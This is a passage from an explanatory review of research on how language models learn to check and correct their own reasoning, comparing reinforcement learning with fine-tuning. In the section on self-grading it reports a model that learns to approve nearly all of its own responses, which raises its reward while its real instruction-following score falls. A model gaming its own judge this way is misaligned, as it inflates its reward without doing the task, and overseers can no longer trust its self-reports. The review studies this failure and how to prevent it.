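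Much of the 1.5B model's 79.8% score after verdict training reflects how often its answers were wrong, since rejecting all of them would have scored 73.4%. On AIME 2024, where 4.6% of its answers were right, 91.7% of its verdicts were right, but rejecting every answer would have scored 95.4%. On the easier MATH500, the model did distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with 81.0% of its verdicts right, compared with 56.8% for approving every answer and 43.2% for rejecting every answer.

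The largest model is the best checker when measured against the baseline of rejecting everything. It averages 17.8 points above that baseline, compared with 6.4 points for the smallest model, even though the smallest has a higher raw score. Pan and colleagues suggest that larger models gain more self-verification ability from pretraining.

### Training on verification alone

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, removed the reward for answers altogether and rewarded models only for judging their own solutions. They used Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models of the same three sizes. At each step, the model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, a program labelled them right or wrong, and the model then judged a selection of them. The researchers put equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in each batch, so approving everything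 would earn only half the possible reward.

After 1,000 training steps, the researchers compared these models with models trained only to answer. The table gives their average accuracy on six mathematics tests and their accuracy in judging solutions written by a different model.

| Model | Solving, answer training | Solving, verification training | Judging, untrained | Judging, answer training | Judging, verification training |
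|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training on verification alone produced about the same solving accuracy as training on answers. One way to judge a solution is to solve the problem again and compare, so rewarding correct judgements can also strengthen the reasoning needed to solve problems.

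The comparison may make verification training look better than it is, because answer training achieved little here. With voting over many attempts at MATH500, the untrained 1.5B model scored 52.2%, the answer-trained model 54.2% and the verification-trained model 55.2%. Pan and colleagues report 73.8% on MATH500 for the untrained 7B model, higher than the 70.9% Chen and colleagues report for it after answer training. The two papers used different test settings, but a stronger answer-training run might have clearly beaten verification training.

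The claim that answer training does not improve judging also depends on model size. It holds for the two smaller models, but in the 7B model answer training improved judging by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from verification training.

The verification-trained models wrote shorter solutions. The 7B model averaged 1,152 tokens after verification training, compared with 4,458 after answer training. Chen and colleagues suggest that the verification-trained model checks its work only when it detects a likely error. A simpler explanation is that answer training lengthened the solutions, whereas verification training was less likely to lengthen them because it never rewarded writing solutions.

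For more direct evidence, the researchers gave the models 1,545 partial solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted mistakes. The verification-trained model reached the right answer much more often than the untrained one, while answer training helped only slightly. As in the OLMo 2 study, a model could reach the right answer by starting again, and the test included no partial solutions without mistakes for comparison.

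Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best average scores for the 1.5B and 7B models (22.7% and 40.3%). The 3B model averaged 29.4% with alternating training, about the same as with verification alone. Mixing both objectives within each step worked less well than alternating at all three sizes.

### When a model grades its own work

In both experiments, a program checked verdicts against reference answers. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, tested using the model's own verdict as the reward. Their tasks were written instructions, such as a request for exactly three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel". Another model turned each request into a checklist. The model being trained wrote a response and then judged whether the response met each item, and its reward rose with the share of items it approved.

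The starting model, a version of Cohere's Command R7B, scored 73.9% on IFEval, a test of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. After 400 training steps in which it graded its own responses, it scored 55.1%, even though its measured reward had risen. The researchers call this *always-yes collapse*, in which the model learns to approve almost every response, whether or not it follows the instructions.

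They give two causes. First, a model tends to be overconfident about the kinds of response it finds easiest to write, so its errors as a writer and as a judge coincide. Second, the same weights write and judge the responses, so an update can raise the reward by improving the responses or by making the judge more lenient, and the training objective treats both the same. Once the judge approves everything, all attempts at a task receive the same reward, which leaves GRPO with no learning signal.

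Another of the paper's experiments, which helps to separate these causes, used a fixed copy of the starting model as the judge. After 200 steps the trained model scored 73.8%, almost exactly its starting score. A judge with the same initial weaknesses as the model was therefore too weak to improve it. The decline seems to require a judge that changes along with the model it grades, although the run with the fixed judge was only half as long.

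Dash and colleagues stabilised self-grading with three additions:

- They trained the judge on examples with known labels and on the model's recent responses, adding the latter only when repeated judgements largely agreed.
- They took several judgements of each item instead of one.
- They penalised approvals on responses that had failed the checklist as a whole.

With labelled examples, three judgements per item and a strong penalty, the score reached 74.8%. A weaker penalty raised it to 75.6%, recent responses to 76.3%, and eight judgements per item to 77.0%. These runs lasted only 100 steps, so they do not show that the model would have remained stable for the 400 steps of the original collapse. Part of the correction also came from outside, through the known labels. Separate, stronger judges that stayed fixed during training raised the score much further, to 84.2% and 85.0% after 500 steps.

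A fine-tuning experiment also supports the use of an outside check. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Xinyu Zhang, 2026) describes five rounds of fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model on its own solutions to school mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote eight solutions per problem, and a filter selected which ones to keep.

| Filter | Start | Best round | Fifth round |
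|---|---|---|---|
| None (one random solution per problem) | 80.5% | 82.1% | 73.2% |
| Right final answer | 80.5% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Most common answer | 80.5% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| Right answer and sound steps | 80.5% | 91.0% | 91.0% |

A program tested the steps by recalculating the arithmetic and looking for contradictory or impossible values. It rejected about 34% of the solutions that had right answers. A typical rejected solution might contain the false step 9 × 5 = 50 and still end with the right answer, 45.

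This need not conflict with the finding that priming works even with wrong answers, because the primed Llama then went through reinforcement learning, which could correct bad habits. The model in Xinyu Zhang's experiment had no such later correction, so each round trained it on whatever had passed the filter in the previous one.

The filter based on the most common answer needs no reference answers, but it did almost as well as the filter that used them. The model already solved about 80% of these problems, so agreement among its attempts was a good sign that they were right. Agreement is misleading on problems where the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

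### Tracking consistency before correctness

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined this difference in ten open-weight models. They trained each model to predict its own accuracy before answering multiple-choice questions on general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The models had to choose an option directly, without a chain of thought, so the test concerned recall rather than step-by-step reasoning.

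Accuracy here is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Consistency measures how strongly the model favours any one option:

Consistency = 1 − H / log(M)

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, which is higher when they are more evenly spread. Consistency is 1 if the model always chooses the same option and 0 if it chooses all of them equally often. Three hypothetical questions with four options show how the two measures can separate:

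| The model's answers | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0 |

A model that can detect only how settled its answer is will predict high accuracy for the first two questions and low accuracy for the third. These predictions match its consistency, but the second is badly wrong about accuracy because the model consistently gives the wrong answer to that question. The strength of its preference does not distinguish that question from the first.

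The ten models behaved much like this on unfamiliar topics. Before training, the percentages they gave when asked had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, predictions from a small probe that read the model's final layer had a correlation of 0.73, even though the test questions came from categories left out of training. But on medical questions, for example, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It predicted high accuracy for many questions on which it consistently chose a wrong option.

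The models' predictions tracked consistency before they tracked accuracy. On the academic and medical questions, the predictions' correlation with consistency peaked early in training and then stayed stable. Later, the predictions for the training questions moved towards true accuracy until they matched it almost perfectly, but on topics outside the training set they continued to follow consistency more closely. The models had learned which training questions they got wrong, but not a general way to detect confident errors.

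After training on arithmetic, Qwen3.5-9B made predictions that correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), even on a category it had not trained on. But that category was easy multiplication, and the training set included harder multiplication as well as easy addition and subtraction. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on academic and medical questions, the models' predictions followed consistency again. Across all the datasets, the closer a question was in meaning to the training questions, the better the predictions tracked accuracy.

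The final layer directly determines the answer probabilities, so a probe there might read consistency from the output the model is about to produce. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a probe halfway through the network. It still tracked consistency, but its advantage in predicting accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared. Information about how consistent an answer is thus seems to be available earlier in the network than information about where the model tends to fail.

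These models had to predict their accuracy from the question alone. A model that writes out its reasoning can sometimes check an answer against the problem, as Qwen did when it compared a result with the Countdown target. This can expose an error even when the model strongly favours the answer. Factual questions don't allow such a check, so a model that reconsiders its answer may only repeat the same mistaken belief.

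## Why reward teaches checking, and why its rise can look sudden

Kang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on examples of corrected errors did not teach models to correct their own, whereas several of the reinforcement learning experiments made checking more common. This is puzzling because a reward for the final answer doesn't show which sentence earned it. Three theoretical papers from 2026 help explain how such a reward can still teach a model to check or backtrack, and when it can't. Each studies a highly simplified model, so its results depend heavily on its assumptions.

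### Producing an answer and deciding whether to keep it

*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reasoning model as doing two jobs. The model produces a candidate answer with some reasoning, then decides whether to stop or try again. The same weights do both jobs, and the researchers separate them only for analysis. They treat phrases such as "Let me recompute" as signs of a decision to retry.

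In their worked example, the question is 7 × 8. The model answers 54, retries, answers 56 and stops. The probability of the whole attempt is a product:

P(attempt) = P(54) × P(retry after 54) × P(56) × P(stop after 56)

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The gradient (∇), which gives the direction in which training moves the weights, is then a sum too. Leaving out GRPO's limit on the size of updates, this attempt moves the weights in proportion to:

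A × [∇log P(54) + ∇log P(retry after 54) + ∇log P(56) + ∇log P(stop after 56)]

The advantage A multiplies all four terms equally, so the reward trains the decisions as well as the answers. Zhao and colleagues call this *balanced gradient attribution*.

Their example model answers correctly 60% of the time, retries after 80% of its wrong answers and stops after 90% of its right ones. Suppose it answers wrongly, retries, answers correctly and stops. With A = 0.5, this attempt pushes the parameter for retrying by +0.099 and the one for stopping by +0.050. It also pushes the parameter for answering correctly by −0.099, because the wrong first answer gets the same credit as the right second one. This error should cancel out over many attempts, because attempts that start with a right answer succeed more often.

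Many developers also penalise the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the one they started from. The penalty uses KL divergence, which adds up the drift token by token. A 300-token answer contributes 300 terms, while a decision, which the analysis treats as a single token, contributes one. The penalty therefore restrains the answers much more than the decisions. Zhao and colleagues argue that SFT resembles this penalty with no reward to offset it. The long answers dominate what the model learns, so it picks up the reflective phrases in its examples but not when to act on them.

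This contrast between reward and imitation is weaker than it looks, because the log-probability of a 300-token answer is a sum of 300 terms, as the paper's appendix shows. Long answers therefore also supply most of the terms in the reward gradient. A better explanation is that A can be positive or negative. Over many attempts, retrying after a wrong answer gains more than it loses, whereas a useless phrase does not. Ordinary SFT raises the probability of every token in its examples and never responds to failure by lowering the probability of the bad decision that caused it.

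The step from KL penalties to SFT is also doubtful. The penalty pulls a model towards the reference model, whereas SFT pulls it towards its examples. If those examples contain good decisions to retry, SFT gives the model a direct signal at each one. In the appendix's separate derivation, the SFT signal for one token depends on the probabilities of later tokens, but the paper's own formula for the SFT gradient is a plain sum over tokens without that dependence.

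The size of the penalty also matters. It counts as much as the reward in the 7 × 8 example, but its weight was 0.001 in the researchers' own reinforcement learning run.

### A test on multiplication

To test the account, Zhao and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit numbers by five-digit numbers. They trained one copy with GRPO and two with SFT, including one on solutions with retries and corrections. They then tested each copy on 100 problems of each size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the sizes.

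| Model | 3 × 3 digits | 3 × 5 | 3 × 6 | 3 × 7 | 3 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 74 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| SFT without retries | 75 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| SFT with retries | 96 | 94 | 49 | 4 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 98 | 92 | 90 | 72 | 34 |

The researchers estimated three probabilities from the responses: that a first answer is right (s), that the model stops after a right answer (k), and that it retries after a wrong one (r). If these stay the same from one try to the next, then:

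accuracy = s × k / [1 − s(1 − k) − (1 − s)r]

After reinforcement learning, k was close to 100%, and r stayed between about 40% and 60% even on the hardest problems. After SFT with retries, k was also high, but r fell towards zero on the harder problems, so the model accepted almost any answer to them. By this measure, reinforcement learning produced verification that also worked on unfamiliar problems, and SFT did not.

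If 20% of first answers are right and the model always keeps them, the formula gives an accuracy of 33% when the model retries after half of the wrong ones. This is close to the 34% the model scored on the largest problems after reinforcement learning.

On the hardest problems, better answering accounts for roughly half of the 34-point gap. This doesn't support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning generalises better mainly because it improves the decisions. The model trained by SFT with retries got none of the 100 largest problems right, so nearly all its first answers must have been wrong. When s is zero, the formula gives an accuracy of zero whatever r is. After reinforcement learning, a little under 20% of first answers were right.

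The test also changed both the training objective and the examples. The SFT models imitated prepared solutions, while the reinforcement-learning model learned from its own attempts. Fine-tuning a fresh copy on the reinforcement-learning model's responses would help to separate their effects.

### The way back from a dead end

Wei and Kim (2026) prove a result about such a case in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, using a maze instead of a language task. The maze forks into W branches, and the target is at the end of one. Each branch has K "diamonds", which are pairs of junctions joined by L parallel paths. A walker coming back from a dead end can easily start heading toward it again in a diamond, because the junction nearer the fork has L paths forward and only one path back.

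The model's choice of each move depends only on its current position and direction, not on earlier moves or the target, so it has to try branches until it reaches the right one by chance. After pretraining, it has learned the map and chooses among the available moves with equal probability.

Wei and Kim first consider SFT on shortest paths to the target. These paths contain only forward moves, so the model learns to keep going forward, but its choices when facing backwards stay as they were after pretraining. In RLVR, by contrast, the model goes down wrong branches and has to come back. They prove that it learns to keep moving in its current direction, whether forward or back.

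The RLVR model is much faster than the SFT model. Suppose each branch has three diamonds with five parallel paths each. After reaching a wrong end, the RLVR model returns to the fork in seven moves. The SFT model turns forward again five times out of six at the near junction of each diamond, and then, as trained, continues all the way to the dead end. By the paper's formulas, it needs about 1,580 moves on average to get back to the fork, and each additional diamond multiplies this by about seven. By the theorem, the whole search takes time proportional to W × K for the RLVR model and W × L^K for the SFT model.

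Wei and Kim also prove that imitation can teach backtracking, since a fresh model learns to backtrack efficiently from SFT on the RLVR model's own paths. In their maze, then, SFT otherwise fails because its examples don't show the way back. This conflicts with the idea that the SFT objective itself prevents a model from learning when to retry. It may still be compatible with Kang and colleagues' result, because the RLVR paths take the maze model through the positions it will later reach, whereas a language model makes errors that its examples may not contain.

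The lack of memory also widens the gap. If a search program stops the model from repeating a move in the same direction, the SFT model's search time falls to W × K × L. A language model can read what it has already written, so the exponential gap may not apply to it.

The reward is 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for the length of the path. In the proof, an attempt ends only when the model reaches the target, so every attempt earns the 1 and all the learning comes from the length penalty. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward had no length penalty, but the model's responses had a maximum length. Wei and Kim expect such a limit to have the same effect as the penalty, but they do not prove it.

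The model also doesn't have to recognise an error, because at a dead end the only possible move is back. The theorem therefore explains how a model can learn to abandon a failed approach efficiently, which resembles a reasoning shift, but not how it learns to tell wrong answers from right ones.

A reward that eventually teaches a behaviour can first make it rarer. In the proof, early in training, reward can make the model less likely to keep going back when it is partway along a branch. A model facing backwards there may be returning from a dead end, or it may have turned round by chance on the way to the target, in which case going back takes it further away. Once its forward moves become reliable, it rarely turns round by chance, and the reward starts to favour going back. Wei and Kim saw a brief dip in the tendency to keep going back in a simulation.

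### Why the training problems matter

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that outcome reward teaches a model to work step by step only if the training data include some easy problems.

In their task, the model gets a jumbled list of links that form two separate chains of n points each, and has to find the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. It writes one point at a time until it reaches the end of either chain, and earns a reward of 1 if that end is the correct one. A problem is easy if the starting point is near the end of its chain.

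If a share c of the problems start within a fixed distance of the end, the model learns to step forward with probability at least 1 − ε in time that grows no faster than n²/(cε²). If every problem starts at least a certain fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

Suppose, for example, that each step has a 10% chance of being a random jump to another part of the puzzle, and is otherwise a step forward. After a jump, the model is equally likely to finish at either end. Starting three steps from the correct end, it succeeds 86.5% of the time, and reducing the chance of a jump to 9% raises this to 87.7%. Starting 100 steps away, the same reduction raises its success rate only from 50.001% to 50.004%. The improvement at each step is the same in both cases, but the average reward barely changes in the long problem.

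The proof relies on several simplifications:

- The network has a single layer with a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer selects which earlier tokens to use, and training changes only the attention weights.
- Training follows the exact average gradient, without the noise of sampled attempts.
- The model already steps forward more often than backward, and has some minimum chance of switching chains.
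- For the positive result, the training problems are either easy or hard, with none in between. The researchers think that this condition is unnecessary.

They also tested the idea on systems of equations with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. When they trained the model only on problems of complexity 15, it solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. When they trained it on an even mix of complexities from 1 to 15, it solved 96.2%. With a mix from 1 to 10, which included no problems as hard as those in the test, it still solved 91.6%. Training on very easy problems alone did not work.

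This theorem is about working step by step on a task where going back wastes effort. A model can solve the task by wandering back and forth along the right chain until it reaches the end, but training reduces the backward steps. Although the reward has no length penalty, shorter routes do better because every extra step is another chance to jump to the wrong chain. In the maze, a model that has gone wrong must go back to reach the target, whereas here it can always follow the links forward. So the same kind of training can make turning back more common in one task and less common in another.

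### A toy model of the rise

A toy model made for this reference shows how a steady reward for checking can produce a sudden rise in checking. Suppose a language model checks its work with probability p, and checking raises its expected reward by a fixed amount Δ. The expected reward is then a constant plus pΔ.

Training doesn't change p directly. It changes the logit z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, while p has to stay between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent moves z in proportion to the slope of the expected reward, at a learning rate η:

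dz/dt = ηΔp(1 − p)

A change in z changes p by a further factor of p(1 − p), so:

dp/dt = ηΔp²(1 − p)²

When checking is rare, p² is tiny. The model gets little evidence that checking helps, and when the logit for checking does rise, the probability hardly moves. At p = 50%, the probability changes about 1,750 times as fast as at p = 0.6%, which was roughly the rate of reflection in the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B.

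The table gives times in units of 1/(ηΔ).

| Starting probability of checking | Time to reach 10% | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 27 |
| 0.6% | about 163 | about 27 |
| 5% | about 12 | about 27 |

A model that starts at 0.6% and rises to 90% spends 86% of that time below 10%, so its graph would show a long plateau followed by a jump. A model that starts at 5% follows the same equation but climbs fairly steadily. Nothing special happens at the apparent jump. The late spikes in R1-Zero's use of "wait" could have arisen this way, even without the higher length limit.

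The squared term is not new. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, derived it for a small problem in which a learner has to choose the right action in each of two situations. They also showed why supervised learning behaves differently. It supplies examples of the right action however rarely the learner would choose it, which removes one factor of p. If every training example includes a check, the toy model becomes:

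dp/dt = ηp(1 − p)²

Going from 0.6% to 10% then takes about 3 units of 1/η, and going from 10% to 90% takes about 13, so the long plateau disappears. This may explain why priming Llama with a few examples had such a large effect in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment. If the examples raise the rate of checking from 0.1% to 5%, the wait before the rise becomes more than 80 times shorter.

Schaul and colleagues found another cause of plateaus that the toy model leaves out. When several skills share the same weights, learning one can slow the learning of another. The next skill starts to improve, slowly at first, only once the leading skill has little left to gain. In their simulations with eight situations, learning passed through several plateaus, each much longer than the last. A model that has to learn both the answer format and checking might go through similar plateaus.

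The toy model's least realistic assumption is that Δ is fixed. In the earlier example, where the model gets 60% of its answers right before checking, Δ is 0.06 if it keeps 90% of those right answers after checking. If it keeps only 75%, Δ is −0.03, and checking becomes rarer under the same equation. On problems that the model fails whether or not it checks, Δ is zero.

Δ also changes as the model improves. Suppose the model that keeps 90% of its right answers learns to get 90% of questions right on the first attempt. If its checking gets no better, Δ falls to −0.06. Reward could then increase checking early in training and reduce it later.

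The plateau also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. Many optimisers enlarge the updates for weights whose gradients are usually small. In the extreme case, the update depends only on the gradient's sign, as in Wei and Kim's proof. The toy model then takes about 2.9 units of 1/η to go from 0.6% to 10% and 4.4 to go from 10% to 90%, with no long plateau. The toy model shows that a smooth rule is enough to produce a jump, but it can't predict when one will occur in real training, which updates very many shared weights from noisy samples.

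### Progress that the score does not show

In the toy model, the logit rises well before most people would notice any change in behaviour. *Grokking* is the best-known example of such hidden progress in neural networks. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), it first came to prominence in small transformers that learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. The network soon fits its training examples but does badly on new ones for a long time, until its accuracy on them suddenly rises.

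One theoretical explanation for the sudden jump is that the network first fits the examples without changing its internal representations much, then slowly reorganises those representations into a general solution. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the jump as the point when the network's output can use the structure that has been forming inside it. Training can therefore still be changing the model while its score is flat.

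Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for reinforcement learning in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. In their task, the model has to apply a list of operations to a starting state in the right order. It can already apply any single operation perfectly, so it only has to learn which one comes next. It earns a reward of 1 if the final state is right. The training problems come in several lengths, each R times the previous one.

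When R is moderate, the model starts to improve on the next length while it is still improving on the current one, and training moves steadily from short problems to long ones. When R is very large, the model masters one length and then appears to stall. During this plateau, success on the short problems continues to sharpen its attention, but its attempts at the longer ones still contain too many errors for the reward to rise. Once its attention is sharp enough, its success rate on the longer problems climbs from 1% to 99% in a small fraction of the time the plateau lasted.

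The researchers found the same pattern when they trained on multiplication problems with different numbers of digits. Progress was steady when the problems covered a gradual range of difficulties, while large gaps in difficulty led to delayed jumps or plateaus that never ended. A developer could therefore turn a gradual rise into a sudden one by removing the problems of intermediate difficulty.

Huang and colleagues connect this pattern with the reported "aha moments" of R1-Zero, but their task involves no checking. Like Ran-Milo and colleagues, they analyse a one-layer transformer and train only its attention. They also prove that SFT can learn long problems on which outcome reward initially gives almost no signal, because SFT supplies feedback at every step. This is another reason to doubt that imitation is inherently the weaker training method. Their examples show every step the model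 needs, unlike shortest paths through a maze.

Larger models can show plateaus too. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports long periods with little signal, followed by abrupt rises, when Qwen3-4B-Instruct and a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model learned to write programs through reinforcement learning. The paper takes this as evidence that reinforcement learning can discover new strategies, not just strengthen old ones. But the toy model produces the same curve when training amplifies a behaviour that the base model already shows 0.6% of the time, so the shape of the curve isn't enough to tell whether an ability is new or was already present but rare.

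### All-or-nothing scoring

Those programming experiments measured the full-pass rate, which gives no credit for a program that passes most but not all of its tests. Scores of this kind can make steady improvement look abrupt. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that this effect explained many of the sudden gains researchers had reported as language models grew larger.

Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the answer is right only if every step is right. If errors are independent, small gains in reliability produce large gains in the score:

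| Reliability of each step | Average number of right steps | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.0 | 4% |
| 95% | 28.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 29.7 | 74% |

The model makes fewer errors at each stage. Someone who plotted only the last column could easily mistake this for a sudden insight.

Tests of self-correction often have this form. To correct a wrong answer, a model may have to notice that something is wrong, find the faulty step, repair it and finish the calculation. If it manages each of these 50% of the time, it corrects about 6% of its errors. At 70% it corrects 24%, and at 90% it corrects 66%. Noticing requires only the first of these four skills, so correction will seem to arrive later and more suddenly than noticing even if all four improve together. This could explain part of the gap Essential AI found between naming a mistake and fixing it.

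A continuous measure, such as Essential AI's perplexity test, can show earlier progress. For spontaneous checking, a researcher could measure the probability a model assigns to "wait" after a planted error and after a correct step, instead of counting how often it writes the word.

Scoring does not explain every jump, though. The probability p in the toy model is a continuous measure, and it still plateaus before rising steeply.

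### Differences between training runs

Most graphs of checking during training come from a single run. Another run with the same settings but a different random seed could look different, because the seed determines details such as the network's initial weights and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to study how much this matters.

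In one task, the networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some networks succeeding and others largely failing. The share that succeeded grew gradually with network size. A researcher who trained only one network at each size could see a sudden jump if the smaller one failed and the larger one succeeded, although other seeds gave a smooth rise.

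Rosie Zhao and colleagues also scored each network by its loss on the token it predicted worst, a continuous measure, and the results still formed two clusters, so the two groups did not come from all-or-nothing scoring. The jumps in individual curves were real in this respect. But the size at which a jump occurred depended partly on chance and was often well above the smallest size at which some networks could succeed.

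The researchers found a similar split in a language model. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its final attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained 80 versions on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions scored close to zero because they failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, some still scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. Much of this jump therefore came from learning the answer format rather than from knowing the answers.

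These experiments varied the size of the network and the mixture of data but did not follow networks through training, so they provide only indirect evidence about when a behaviour appears. They also reset part of a trained language model instead of repeating its pretraining, which would have been far more expensive.

Chance could nevertheless strongly affect when checking takes off during reinforcement learning. When 0.6% of attempts contain a check, only about 9% of groups of 16 attempts contain any, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts can matter. Suppose early luck leaves three runs from the same base model with checking rates of 0.4%, 0.6% and 0.8%. In the toy model, they take about 247, 163 and 120 units of time to reach 10%, then only another 27 each to reach 90%. Every run rises sharply, but the average over many such runs would climb much more gradually. Researchers who repeat a run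 should therefore plot each run's curve as well as the average.

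## How children learn to monitor their own thinking, compared with models

Developmental psychologists have long disagreed about whether children's thinking changes gradually or in jumps. They have had to rely on widely spaced observations and on group averages that hide individual learning curves. Both problems also make it hard to tell when a model starts checking itself. Many of the psychologists' methods would work on checkpoints saved during a model's training. There is little evidence, though, on whether children and models learn to check themselves in similar ways.

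### Stages and overlapping waves

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described development as a series of stages with abrupt transitions between them. One of his best-known experiments tests conservation, the understanding that the amount of something stays the same when its shape changes. A child sees two identical glasses holding equal amounts of liquid, and an adult pours the liquid from one into a narrower glass, where it stands higher. Younger children tend to say that the narrower glass contains more, while older ones know that the amount hasn't changed. Piaget thought that a child who makes this transition replaces one way of thinking with another.

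Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, used addition as the main example to argue that such accounts are too simple. Psychologists believed that six- and seven-year-olds add by counting up from the larger number, so that 3 + 6 becomes "6, 7, 8, 9". They called this the min strategy because the number of counts equals the smaller (minimum) number. Their evidence was that children took longer as the smaller number increased.

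Siegler found the same pattern in the average times, but he also asked the children how they had solved each problem. They reported the min strategy on only 36% of trials, so the theory that the averages supported was wrong about most trials. Most children used at least three methods. When a child reported the min strategy, the size of the smaller number explained 86% of the variation in solution times. It explained less than 40% for each of the other methods.

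Siegler later described this as overlapping waves, in which several strategies coexist and how often the child uses each one rises and falls with experience. In Siegler's computer simulation, the chance of using a strategy depends on how fast and accurate it has been, and a new strategy gets a temporary bonus for novelty. The program gives an answer retrieved from memory only if the link between problem and answer is strong enough. Otherwise it chooses a strategy again.

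The program has no separate process for reflecting on its strategies, yet it chooses strategies that suit the problem. A well-timed change of strategy is therefore weak evidence that a child or a model is reflecting.

The simulation also shows how a useful strategy can fade. The more accurately it counts, the sooner it stops counting, because each correct count strengthens its memory of the right answer. A similar process may explain why the coding agent ran fewer tests as its success rate rose.

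### Watching a discovery as it happens

For decades, according to Science News' *Learning in Waves*, researchers mainly took snapshots of children's abilities. Snapshots can show that a strategy has appeared, but not how. The alternative is the microgenetic method, which *The Microgenetic Method* (1991) defines by three features: researchers observe individual children throughout a change, observe often relative to the speed of the change, and analyse every trial.

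Siegler and Eric Jenkins used this method to study how children discover the min strategy, which is to add by counting up from the larger number. They chose four- and five-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing the strategy and gave them addition problems over many sessions. After each problem they asked how the child had solved it and compared the reply with a video. This let them find the exact trial on which each child first used the strategy.

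In Siegler's interim report, seven of nine children discovered the strategy over about 30 sessions, some within the first five and others only after the 25th. *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses* (Jones and VanLehn, 1991) describes the later published study, in which seven of eight children discovered it over 11 weeks. An average over these children would have shown a gradual rise, even though each discovery happened on a particular trial.

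Some of the children realised they had found a better method, but others said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. Children can therefore use a strategy before they report using it. Similarly, counting reflective words in a model's output misses checks that the model makes without mentioning them.

Children discovered the strategy without getting stuck. They first used it on problems that were not especially hard, such as 2 + 5 and 4 + 3, and some had already solved the same problem the old way. They were, however, slower than usual on the discovery trial and just before it.

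The children did not immediately adopt the min strategy after discovering it, either. In the interim report, they used it on only 15% of the trials on which they counted. The researchers then introduced problems such as 24 + 3, where counting from one takes 27 counts and counting on from 24 takes three. Within two sessions the share rose to 65%, and it stayed high when the researchers went back to ordinary problems. The interim report says that the new problems also helped the remaining children discover the strategy, but Jones and VanLehn say that the problems only increased its use among children who had already discovered it.

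Jones and VanLehn built a program that makes a similar series of changes without getting stuck. It records when each counting step works, and revises the conditions for using a step only after a lot of experience. One early revision has no effect on the program's behaviour but prepares for a later change of strategy. An observer who saw only the behaviour would miss this preparation, just as they would miss the hidden progress in grokking.

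Of the studies of models, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's is the closest to a microgenetic study. They gave the same problems to checkpoints 50 steps apart and classified every trace. Developers could observe even more closely, because the model writes out every attempt it trains on during reinforcement learning. If they kept those attempts, they could look for the first useful check instead of inferring from the next checkpoint when it appeared.

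### Monitoring and control in children

The psychologist John Flavell introduced the concept of metacognition. *Metacognitive Precursors* explains that Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens later divided it into two levels. The object level is the task a person is working on, and the meta-level is the person's representation of that work. *Monitoring* carries information from the object level to the meta-level, and *control* uses that information to change the work at the object level. A pupil who judges that she doesn't know a Spanish word is monitoring, and when she decides to study it again, she is exercising control. In the pen-counting example, doubting 92 would correspond to monitoring, and reworking the product would correspond to control.

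The earliest evidence of monitoring comes from infants who cannot yet describe their thoughts. Goupil and Kouider (2016), in *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, hid a toy in one of two boxes while 29 infants aged 18 months watched. After a delay of 3 to 12 seconds, each infant pointed to a box and then searched it. The toy was out of reach, so searching did not reveal whether the choice was right. Infants searched longer after correct choices, but only at the three-second delay, which was also the only delay at which they chose better than chance.

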